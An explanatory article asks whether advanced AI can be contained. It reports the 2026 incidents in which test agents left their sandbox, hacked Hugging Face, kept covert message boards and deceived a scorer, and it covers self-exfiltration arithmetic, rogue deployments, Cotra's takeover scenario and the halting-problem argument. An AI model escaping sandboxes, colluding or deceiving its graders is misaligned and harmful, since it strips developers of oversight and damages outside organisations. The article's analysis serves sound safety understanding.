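# Can advanced AI systems be contained?

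## What are people asking when they ask whether AI can be contained?

Containing an AI system means keeping it within limits that people set on the computers and networks it can reach, the actions it may take, and where copies of it can run. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers have long run untrusted programs inside restricted environments. It became widely debated in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, disclosed that models under test had left such environments and broken into other organisations' computers. Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* recounts these events.

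People who ask whether AI can be contained often mean different things. Some are asking whether a single system can be confined to one computer, some whether AI can be stopped in an emergency, and some whether the spread of the whole technology can be controlled. These questions have different answers, and a few basic terms help explain why.

### The basic terms

A modern AI system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers adjusted during training, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A large model has billions of weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models to itself, so customers send it requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight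 model, such as the Chinese company Moonshot with its Kimi K3, publishes the weights for anyone to download.

On its own, a model only produces output, usually text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, which are software it can call to open a file, run a command or fetch a web page, and let it take one action after another to complete a task.

Suppose a company assigns a coding agent to fix a bug in one program. The company lets the agent edit one folder and contact one package server, a machine that supplies the ready-made pieces of software most programs depend on. Without those pieces, the agent could not test its fix. The agent is not allowed to access anything else, including the payroll files in the next folder, the company's email and the rest of the internet.

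The agent's scope is the set of actions and targets that the company has authorised for this task. Setting a scope does not by itself prevent the agent from exceeding it. The sandbox is the restricted computing environment in which the agent runs, and it limits what the agent can read, change or contact. Egress is traffic that leaves the sandbox, and here the only permitted egress is to the package server. Scope and sandbox seldom match exactly. For example, the company authorised downloads, but the connection used to request packages can also carry other data. An agent that used the server to pass notes to a second agent would exceed its scope while staying within the sandbox's limits.

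This is close to a real arrangement. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes agents at OpenAI whose only allowed outbound connection was a proxy for a package registry. By late May 2026 the agents had a route to the open internet, and soon they were using the proxy as a shared message board.

### Three questions under one word

The word "containment" has encouraged some of the confusion. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) describes two older uses, the American foreign policy of limiting Soviet expansion and the shell around a nuclear reactor. A shell holds one dangerous object in one place, whereas a foreign policy tries to limit something already at large and needs allies. People discussing AI switch between these meanings, and since 2026 they have often used the word to mean an off switch as well.

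People may be asking whether they can keep one system inside a computing environment. For the coding agent, the question is whether it can change anything outside its folder or reach any machine besides the package server. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, doubts that such barriers will last. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that he said at a conference in August 2026 that he did not expect people to keep control "in the simple way of just outthinking them so they can't escape". He also said there that nobody really knows what AI will be like in ten years. His forecast is about systems cleverer than their keepers, and it does not address how well a carefully built sandbox holds today's coding agents.

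One question is whether people can stop an AI system once it is acting. By then the boundary may have failed, or the agent may be doing damage without having crossed it, for instance by deleting the contents of a folder it was told to repair. President Trump is confident that people can intervene, saying they "always have something to stop them". *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) includes his remark but notes that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull.

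The two positions are less opposed than they look. Trump was picturing a robot, one machine in front of its owner, and he has expert support for that case. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, who considers a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" and a global one "an almost impossible thing to do". The two cases differ in how many places the system is running in and whether anyone knows where they are.

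Can people keep a technology from spreading or being misused? This question doesn't concern any particular agent. Even if the company's sandbox is perfect, someone in another country may run the same model without one and instruct it to attack a bank. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, wrote of containing and aligning superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than people, that "All of humanity needs to do it, together, all the time." He places this duty on every laboratory, start-up and government, and adds that bad actors and garage tinkerers are a further problem.

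Open-weight models illustrate the difficulty. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards a company can place around a closed model become "effectively meaningless" once the weights are public. People also disagree about whether limiting the spread of models is desirable, which they rarely do about sandboxes. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Nvidia and Suleyman's employer, Microsoft, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing that defenders need tools comparable to those of attackers. One case supports their argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's investigators turned to open-weight models because the guardrails on leading closed ones had misclassified their work as an attack.

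Arguments go wrong when people treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point objected that AI is on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. This is surely true of AI in general, but it is a weaker objection to the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to halt their own systems. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that because a developer can cut the power to its own servers, a model that strangers are running at home can be stopped too.

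The questions are still connected, because a failure in one place changes the problem in the next. Vermeer's methods for isolating a system work only while defenders know where it is running. If the coding agent stays in its sandbox, stopping it means ending a process on one known computer. If it has started programs elsewhere, the company has to find them first. If a copy of the weights has got out, the company faces the problem of spread.

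### Contained and aligned

A contained system cannot do what it is forbidden to do, whereas an aligned system does not try to. Alignment is the degree to which a system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Suleyman makes the same distinction, defining "contain" as to secure and control, and "align" as to make a system care enough about people not to harm them. Either containment or alignment would keep the coding agent away from the payroll files, and someone who looked only at the files could not tell which had done so.

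Containment and alignment are different sorts of thing, however. Writing about ordinary software, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973) observes in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* that confinement is a constraint someone can impose when a program runs, not an intrinsic property of the program. So the same model may be contained on the company's computer but not on a stranger's laptop. Alignment, to the extent a model has it, comes from training and is copied along with the weights, though people who download an open-weight model can alter it to remove its safety constraints.

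The evidence differs too. If the sandbox's log shows that the agent tried to open the payroll files and failed, the company learns that the barrier held and that the agent did not behave as the company intended. An empty log is harder to interpret. The agent may be aligned, may never have come across the payroll files, or may have used a path that the log does not cover. Similarly, Lampson noticed that an untrustworthy program generally leaves no sign when it leaks its customer's data, although it leaves wrong results when it does its job badly. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that people cannot contain what they cannot see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

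"Trying" does not require malice either. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", told Egan that the agents in the 2026 incidents were amoral, not evil, and were only trying to complete their goals. It is hard to tell from a news interview whether he is right about what went on inside them, but this matters less for containment than it might seem. If the coding agent needs a package that the permitted server does not have, it may look for another server just to complete its task. The sandbox has to stop that search just as it would stop a deliberate attempt at escape.

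Containment also has a limit that a better sandbox can't remove. The agent can write a harmful repair inside its own folder without crossing any boundary, and the company will release the harm outside the sandbox when it installs the repaired program. Guaranteed alignment would prevent this, but James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that guaranteeing alignment is still an open challenge.

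### Technical, social and legal containment

When asked whether the 2026 incidents raised worries about the technology or the people in charge of it, Mickens said both. Technical containment acts on the system itself, while social and legal containment affect it only through the people and organisations that build and run it.

| Kind of containment | What it acts on | Who enforces it | How it fails |
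|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: software, hardware or physical isolation | The AI system: the files, machines and networks it can reach | Engineers at the developer, or at the company running the agent | Someone leaves a path open by mistake, or the system defeats a working barrier |
| Social: norms, professional practice, public pressure, voluntary agreements | People and firms that build or run AI | Colleagues, customers, rivals, the press | A firm that holds back loses ground to one that does not, and nobody can compel either |
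| Legal: binding duties, penalties, licences, treaties | People and firms within a government's reach | Regulators, courts, governments acting together | Lawmakers fail to agree, the rule stops at a border, or the technology has already spread |

The coding agent could be subject to all of these at once. Its sandbox is a technical constraint, a custom that the company's engineers read every change before release is a social one, and a law making the company pay for damage to a stranger's computer would be a legal one.

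Social restraint is under strain. Suleyman describes a collective action problem in which less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely than safer ones. In 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and executives at competing AI companies signed statements asking the US government to help coordinate a slowdown, and Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* gives the same reason: no company could risk pausing alone. Such a request is an attempt to turn social containment into legal containment, but legislation has been slow. On 16 September 2026, the US Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one emergency-shutdown bill, and ITPro expected that months might pass before any such bill became law. Timing matters because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls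 can still help after that, but only at the right chokepoints.

In practice the kinds depend on one another. A kill-switch law creates a legal duty to maintain a technical device, but a person still has to decide to use it. Vermeer doubts that the person would, even where the device is trivial to build, because shutting a system down loses a company money and weakens its competitive position. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies "have no prayer" without the right policies in place beforehand.

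### A short history

Lampson's 1973 note addressed a problem unrelated to AI. A customer runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. The simplest rule Lampson could find was total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program. He judged this impractical because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can carry information. The program's effect on how fast the machine runs can also carry information, and he called such paths, "not intended for information transfer at all", covert channels. His more workable rule was that any program a confined program calls must also be confined or be trusted. By that rule the coding agent's package server is a trusted program, and the agent's confinement is only as reliable as that server. Lampson thought that a trustworthy supervisor was possible,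 but he conceded that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. Where blocking a covert channel would take too many resources, he suggested limiting how much could leak through it.

In the 1990s, people began to argue about whether a mind could be confined. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in 1993 that confining a superhuman intelligence was impractical. He imagined a person locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly, and argued that the prisoner would sooner or later give them helpful advice that happened to set the prisoner free. Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the idea into a role-playing experiment about an AI in a "box", and around 2012 Roman Yampolskiy, Nick Bostrom and others debated whether a boxed system that only answered questions would be safe. Later attempts to prove containment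 impossible grew out of that debate. All this concerned machines that did not exist, and containment kept its reputation as science fiction. Mickens recalls that as recently as 2025 some people told researchers working on stronger sandboxes that they were "guarding against a sci-fi eventuality". The disclosures of July 2026 followed. Anthropic attributed its own case to human error involving an evaluation partner, and Mickens cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify either company's account. In August, Egan reports, Meta disclosed that one of its agents had also hacked into another organisation's systems.

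## What would "transcending containment" mean in practice?

An agent can cross one boundary while the others hold, so an "escape" need not be a single event that ends containment. Newspapers might use the word both for an agent that signs in to a server it should not have accessed and for a model running on rented machines in another country. A company can cut off the agent's access to the server within minutes, but it might never find the rented machines. A six-step scale distinguishes such cases.

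| Step | What people would observe | Has it happened outside tests, as of October 2026? | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acting outside scope with existing access | An agent uses permitted tools or accounts for a purpose nobody authorised | Yes | Usually, apart from damage already done |
| 2. Reaching systems outside the sandbox | Traffic to machines that should be out of reach | Yes | People can close the route, but cannot take back what the agent read or sent |
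| 3. Leaving something behind | Messages, files, accounts or programs remain after the run ends | Yes | Yes, once people have found all of it |
| 4. Self-exfiltration: the model causes its own weights to be copied out | A very large transfer from wherever the developer keeps the weights | Not established | Only if people find and delete every copy |
| 5. Running independently | Copies work on computers that no responsible person controls, and pay for or take more | Not established for a model, though agents have run smaller programs on other firms' machines | Yes, while people can locate the machines and shut them off |
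| 6. Surviving removal | Copies reappear after an organised effort to delete them | Not established | Not by the efforts made so far |

"Outside tests" means on real systems that nobody had set up for the test. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face counts because, although OpenAI's agents were taking a test at the time, Hugging Face's computers were not part of it. "Not established" means only that there is no firm evidence of a case. It doesn't rule out a theft that nobody noticed.

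### The steps that agents have already taken

The message board on OpenAI's package server began as an example of the first step. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents did not exploit a flaw to set it up, because the shared credentials OpenAI had given them for downloading software also let them write files. A security tool that looks for broken barriers would not have detected this.

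By July, agents had gotten past OpenAI's network controls and were running commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face could replace the passwords the agents took, but it could not undo the copying of private data, some of which the agents had moved to public pages.

An agent normally works on its task, submits an answer and stops, and whatever it worked out along the way is lost. If it leaves a note or a file, a later agent can start where it finished. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a storage area, and used them to regain administrator access to the package server. No program had to keep running in the meantime, so searching only for suspicious programs would have missed the danger. OpenAI's responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents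 had used for messages.

A breach may also leave traces that are harder to see. OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July and tightened its settings, but on 8 July agents set up a new message board by another route. OpenAI notes that it had trained these agents while the earlier board was open. If that training rewarded the use of message boards, which is plausible but unproven, the habit remained in the agents' weights after the clean-up, where no search of the servers would have found it.

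The model itself stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. This limited how bad the incident could become, because OpenAI would have had nothing to switch off if the model had been running elsewhere. The programs that agents placed at Hugging Face fetched instructions and sent back results, but they did not contain the model that was writing the instructions. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Dwarkesh Patel cites Hugging Face's own report that the agents had built a fleet of programs that restarted themselves across 11 machines, so Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild a core cluster. Even so, Patel says, something at OpenAI's end finally stopped the agents.

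### How long would it take to copy a model out?

Self-exfiltration would change that, and its physical requirements are easy to work out. A model with one trillion parameters, or individual weights, takes up 1 terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. The time needed to move it is its size divided by the speed of the connection.

A connection of 1 gigabit a second carries 125 million bytes a second, so transferring a trillion bytes takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte a second, the same transfer takes a million seconds, or nearly 12 days.

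A speed limit of this kind only slows the transfer of the weights, so it helps only if somebody notices the transfer before it ends. The internet access that led to the Hugging Face attack began on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents came on 19 July. If, hypothetically, the agents had begun sending out a one-terabyte model on 8 July, they would have finished the same day at 1 gigabit a second. At 1 megabyte a second, they would have sent about 95 per cent of it by the time of the alert. With a limit ten times stricter, the full transfer would have taken almost four months, and only about a tenth of the model would have been sent by the time of the alert.

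The limit also has to apply to the total data leaving the building. About 1,200 agents used the July message board. If each had its own limit of 1 megabyte a second, together they could move a terabyte in 14 minutes. Storing each parameter in half a byte, which engineers often do although it reduces quality somewhat, would halve the sizes and transfer times given here.

Such a limit restricts agents' normal work less than one might expect, because they download much more than they upload. A coding agent downloads large packages but sends out only short requests, and a megabyte holds about a million characters of English text. But a limit on volume protects little besides the weights, because other sensitive data is much smaller. A stolen password is a few dozen bytes. The agents in July took one private file of 731 megabytes, which would pass through a 1-megabyte-a-second limit in about 12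 minutes. A developer that relied on slow connections might therefore keep its model from being stolen but fail to stop agents from breaking into other companies.

The copy needs enough memory at its destination to hold all its weights at once. A server with eight AI chips of 141 gigabytes each has 1,128 gigabytes, which fits the terabyte of weights and leaves 128 gigabytes for the work in progress, so one server is roughly enough. Developers need enormous data centres to train a leading model, but a stolen copy could run anywhere with one such server, including a rented one, and people searching for it would have to consider all of those places. But one server would support only a small operation. A group on the scale of July's would need more, and each additional server would give an owner another chance to notice.

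Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, helped investigate the July incident and afterwards still described self-exfiltration as something agents might do. She also pointed out that agents unable to take their own weights might instead start an open-weight model on an outside computer and instruct it to help them. They would only need to send out the instructions, and no practical limit on outgoing traffic would block a page of text.

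### Could a copy keep itself running?

A stolen copy of a model does nothing while it sits on a disk. To operate for long without its developer, it needs a computer to run on, and someone has to pay for that computer or fail to notice that it is in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has measured some of the abilities this would take and reports the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, dated 18 December 2025 (AI Security Institute, 2025).

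UK AISI's benchmark, RepliBench, divides self-replication into obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and staying there. Its tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's account of the design, the tests run in a sandbox and, where possible, use simulated versions of the outside companies. The institute tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time.

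The best model of early 2023 succeeded on less than 5 per cent of these tasks. By the summer of 2025, two leading models succeeded on more than 60 per cent. Models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them.

To replicate in the real world, a model would have to complete every stage in sequence without being caught, so a score of 60 per cent does not mean it would succeed six times in ten. If there were four stages, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all four would be about 13 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because an agent can try again after a failure, or lower, because staff at real banks and cloud companies look into odd requests. UK AISI judged that the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions,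 and it had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

The benchmark is more informative when models fail. UK AISI reasons that a model unable to do the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but it does not claim that a model able to do them all could replicate. As scores rise, developers lose this argument for safety, even though no one has shown that the models can replicate on their own.

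Those scores are for models that are now more than a year old. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives a more recent assessment, though it is a judgement rather than a score. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and asked whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on its own without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security measures. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies could withdraw without explanation and hold back private information, and METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to its assessment.

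A rogue deployment can run inside the developer's own data centre. The weights, chips and electricity are already there, so the agents would not need to copy anything out or pay for anything. They would be running independently without leaving the data centre, so there would be no self-exfiltration, and even a perfect limit on outgoing traffic would not affect them.

### When does an escape become a loss of control?

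The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) defines "loss of control" as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) quotes and adopts this definition. People often use the term more loosely, for anything an AI system does that its developer did not intend.

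The July incident meets much of the first condition, since the agents attacked Hugging Face for days without anyone at OpenAI knowing. It falls short of the second. OpenAI stopped the tests concerned within about a day of the alert, although it did not find and shut down one further version of the model until 29 July. The recovery was expensive for two companies, but hardly extreme by Gruetzemacher's standard of a global catastrophe. He acknowledges that there is no generally agreed definition and that other frameworks use broader ones.

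He adds a distinction between the two kinds of difficulty. People need response plans for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly, but if it would be impossible, they can only prepare beforehand to prevent the situation from arising. Regaining control could be impossible even without extinction, for example if people were permanently marginalized.

He also includes cases in which no system tries to undermine anyone. People might come to depend on AI so heavily that they could not agree to switch it off, or many systems might interact faster than anyone could supervise. People could lose control of AI in either of these ways without any of the six steps taking place, because no agent would need to leave a sandbox or copy a file.

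The steps are still useful as warnings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes behaviour that undermines control as an early sign of loss-of-control scenarios and as already a major obstacle to safety testing. It also warns that once a model's weights are published, the risks spread irreversibly. A stolen copy would be just as hard to recall.

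### How far towards a takeover did July 2026 go?

In the most widely discussed assessment of the July incident, a personal essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra wrote that the incident felt more than 50 per cent of the way to a full AI takeover. She and two colleagues had already spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

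Cotra meant this as a distance, not a probability. The near end is the typical "reward hack" of six months earlier, in which a single agent gets a good score without doing the work, for instance by editing the test it is supposed to pass. The far end is a takeover of the world that begins with a takeover of the AI company. She thought the events of July were past the midpoint.

Her reasons concern how the agents behaved more than what they reached. More than a thousand agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were working together on projects that outlasted any single agent's run. Some gave up their own chance of success to get information for the others. At least 96 of the records she studied contained commands disguised as other commands. She argued that another jump of the same size could give agents a strong motive to set up a hidden rogue deployment, and that leading agents would probably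 be capable of it within six months.

She then sketched how the problem might grow. A hidden group of perhaps 100 or 10,000 agents could recruit each new model as the company finished training it, and interfere with the tools that staff use for monitoring. Meanwhile the company would be choosing to hand more of its research to AI systems, so the group would gain influence without having to seize it. Eventually, governments and armies might depend on systems that the group controlled. She therefore fears a model deployed inside a company more than a copy loose on the internet.

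Cotra's six-month timeframe applies to the hidden deployment, and she did not predict a takeover in early 2027. One reader of the essay considered possible takeover mechanisms, such as a biological weapon or a sudden coup by robots, and thought most would not be available within six months. That would be a fair challenge to a prediction of takeover by then. The later stages depend on further assumptions, in particular that nobody discovers the group while the company keeps handing over its work, and the July incident offers little evidence about those assumptions.

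Others blamed OpenAI's security and asked why the tests were not run on machines that weren't connected to any network. OpenAI stresses that the models ran without the safeguards of its public products, and that most of the activity came from a research prototype trained for persistence and never intended for release. These facts are a good reason not to expect the same behavior from a chatbot on someone's phone, but they are a weaker answer to Cotra, because her scenario requires unreleased models with weak safeguards working inside an AI company.

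The strongest evidence against Cotra's view comes from her own investigation. The agents paid almost no attention to people. They worked hard to deceive the automatic scorer, but when agents gained control of a cluster on 19 July, they were so conspicuous that OpenAI's security staff soon shut them down. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this was among the most comforting facts about the incident, but that it gave her limited comfort because the agents had planned around the scorer after reading a paper that described one. If the paper had said that people check the results, she thinks, the agents would probably have made an equally ambitious effort to deceive people. Nobody has tested this, although it would be possible to do so.

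Patel shares her concern but thinks AI systems may not be rapidly improving themselves until the 2030s. Cotra accepts that a slower pace would give people more chances to notice a hidden group, but doubts it would guarantee discovery. Jack Clark draws a different lesson in *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026). The agents' cooperation alarms him because people have always found it hard to coordinate, and the agents managed it quickly and without instruction.

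The events of July went no further than the third step of the six-step scale. Cotra's figure of "more than 50 per cent" is higher because she is assessing different things, how far agents will go and how well they work together. There is no unit for either, so her figure is best read as an expression of alarm by an informed investigator rather than a measurement.

### Why no wish for freedom is needed

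None of the six steps depends on the machine being conscious or wanting to be free, the usual motives in stories about escaping machines. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". It also quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped to write the company's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune also suggested that the models may not have regarded what they were doing as cheating. The investigation published a month later makes that hard to believe, given how much effort went into hiding the cheating from the scorer, though that effort was still aimed at getting a good score.

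The coding agent that looks for a second package server illustrates instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means because some things are useful for almost any goal. Leaving a note helps if the run may end before the work is finished. More computing power helps with almost any long task, and so does a copy of the model that will continue after the original stops. An agent could arrive at each of these steps by considering only what would help it finish its task, which might be the only aim people gave it.

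The sacrifices in July suggest that the agents were not trying to save themselves. One agent with much of its budget left agreed to end its own run early so that others could learn how the scorer worked. It reasoned in writing that its own chance of success was already close to zero. An agent seeking its own survival or freedom would probably have refused, yet such behaviour made the group more effective and the incident worse.

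In the most extreme case, an AI system could persist outside containment without even having a goal. Computer worms, small programs that copy themselves between machines, can persist for years without a mind. Patel suggests that AI systems could do the same, because there will always be badly secured computers, and the systems that happen to spread to them will be the ones that remain. If many copies got loose and people deleted most of them, the survivors would be the hardest to find, whether or not they had tried to hide.

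## Is it provably impossible to contain a superintelligent system?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can work out, and much of the press took it for a proof. Its central theorem is sound, but it shows only that no program can always tell harmful programs from harmless ones, and people can keep a system within boundaries without such a program. Older arguments for the same conclusion depend on how fast or clever a superintelligence would be, so they may turn out to be right but are not proofs.

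### The halting problem

Some programs eventually stop, such as one that counts to ten, while others run forever, such as one that counts upward without limit. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop.

The usual version of the argument starts by supposing that such a procedure exists. A programmer could then write a program, called Contrary here, that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Now suppose the programmer gives Contrary its own text. If the procedure's answer is that Contrary stops, Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is that Contrary runs forever, it stops. The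 procedure is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

Computer scientists call a problem like this undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program. Individual cases can still be easy, and anyone can see that the program that counts to ten will stop.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligent machine as a program that receives the state of the world as its input and acts on the world according to what it computes. They call the machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a way to decide whether running a given program on a given input will harm anyone. The proof that no general way exists has five steps:

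1. Suppose that someone has written a harm checker that always finishes and is always right.
2. Take any program, T, and any input for it. Write a new program that first runs T, cut off from the outside world, and then carries out a routine that harms people.
3. The new program reaches the harmful routine only if T stops. So it harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Give the new program to the harm checker. The answer "harmful" means that T stops, and the answer "harmless" means that it never does.
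5. The checker has now solved the halting problem for T, and T could have been any program. Since no procedure can do that, the harm checker cannot exist.

A perfect harm checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A simple program can test the even numbers in order, stop testing at the first exception, and then run a harmful routine. That program is dangerous only if the conjecture is false, so the checker can't classify it correctly without settling the conjecture. The same is true of every other question of that form.

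All this applies to any software, intelligent or not. To extend the argument to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any program, that its input can include anything such a program could run on, and that it can perform at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

They also draw on Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem, which extends undecidability from halting to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. They argue that people may not even know when superintelligence has arrived, since no procedure can recognise it in every program. That limit applies to procedures that inspect code, but people have other ways of finding out. For example, they noticed that machines were superhuman at chess when machines beat the world's best players,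 without needing a general test.

### What the proof leaves open

A sandbox blocks certain actions when a program attempts them, so it does not have to predict harm. Suppose the harmful routine in the proof's program needs a network connection, and an engineer runs the program in a sandbox without one. The routine fails to connect if T stops and never starts if T runs forever, so the engineer does not need to know whether T will stop.

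Complete isolation works in the same way, and Alfonseca and colleagues do not claim to have ruled it out. They mention placing a system in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, and object that this would give up the enormous benefits a superintelligence could bring. That objection is reasonable, but it concerns usefulness rather than computability.

The theorem does matter when the harm comes through something the boundary allows. For example, the sandbox lets the coding agent's harmful repair through, so somebody has to judge whether it is safe to install, and no automatic reviewer can be right about every possible repair.

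Even there, the reviewer's mistakes need not be dangerous. Suppose the company installs a repair only if its software finds, within an hour, a proof that the repair is harmless. This rule always produces a decision. If the proofs are sound and the definition of harm is correct, it never approves a harmful repair, though the theorem guarantees that it will reject some harmless ones. The rule fails to meet the definition of "containable" only because that definition requires the strategy to allow everything harmless.

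This rule is difficult to use in practice because nobody has defined "harm to people" precisely enough for a proof, and nobody can prove much about what a large AI model will do. Under the rule, a leading model as a whole could not be run. Engineers can prove narrower properties, for instance that a program never writes outside one folder, and these are often the properties needed for a boundary.

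Turing's machines also differ from real computers in having unlimited memory. A computer with a fixed amount of memory and no new input has a limited number of possible states. If it runs for more steps than it has states, it must have repeated a state, so it will never stop. The halting problem is therefore decidable for real computers. This is of limited practical help, because even 300 bits of memory, enough to store about 37 letters, allow roughly 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

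Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty with "busy beavers". A busy beaver is the machine that, among all those of a given size that eventually stop, leaves the most symbols on its tape. When they wrote, mathematicians had exact answers only for machines with fewer than five states, and about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. Alfonseca and colleagues reasoned that a superintelligence must be far harder to judge than these simple machines. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, partly by analysing the hardest machines one at a time. Undecidability had never ruled out such a proof. But the problem is vastly harder with six states, where the record-holder in the 2021 paper runs for more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps.

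### How the authors read it, and a reply

The paper is more cautious than its title. It notes that accepting approximate answers has allowed progress on other incomputable problems, and that the best case for containment is therefore an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". It also points out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events leading to a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day without worrying about it. It expresses doubt that people can count on the same practical safety with a superintelligence, and states that computability theory cannot settle the matter.

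The publicity went further, with Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, describing the containment algorithm as "unusable" in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. This is true of an algorithm that must wait until it is certain, however long that takes, but a company could set a deadline and treat the lack of an answer as a refusal. Manuel Alfonseca told Yuan (2021) that even human-level AI would be impossible to control fully, and asked whether a human being can be controlled in all circumstances. No one can be, but prisons still hold most of their prisoners. Alfonseca also accepted that the theorem will remain a theoretical exercise if such systems never arrive.

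The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a reply within weeks. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) objects that engineers work with particular programs and never have to judge arbitrary ones. It points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable.

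This reply is correct but incomplete, because one particular program may be able to run all the others. The software that runs Python scripts is a single, well-understood program, yet nobody can work out in general what it will do, because that depends on the script. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could also run any program. CSER answers that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary either.

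Developers have mostly done the opposite. Coding agents are useful largely because they write and run new programs. But even a program that can run any code has limits that people can know in advance. For example, no Python script can send a message over the network from a computer with no network connection, and people can know this without understanding the script.

CSER's researchers dispute the claim that mathematics has already proved safety work pointless, but they do not suggest that advanced AI will be easy to predict. They write that complex programs can have unintended consequences and that this is a great potential source of risk.

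### Would a faster mind always get out?

The halting argument applies to any machine that can run any program, even an unintelligent one, but Vinge's older argument depends on intelligence. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a prisoner who is locked in a house and thinks a million times faster than the guards. At that ratio, a ten-minute discussion among the guards gives the prisoner 19 years to prepare for their next question.

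Vinge calls a mind that differs from a human one only in speed "weakly superhuman". A "strongly superhuman" mind would also differ in kind, and he finds it hard to say what it would be like. His argument about the house needs only the weak version, but it also assumes that the prisoner can discover, mostly by thinking, advice that would lead to its release. The masters must also be willing to act on its advice and fail to recognise what this advice will do.

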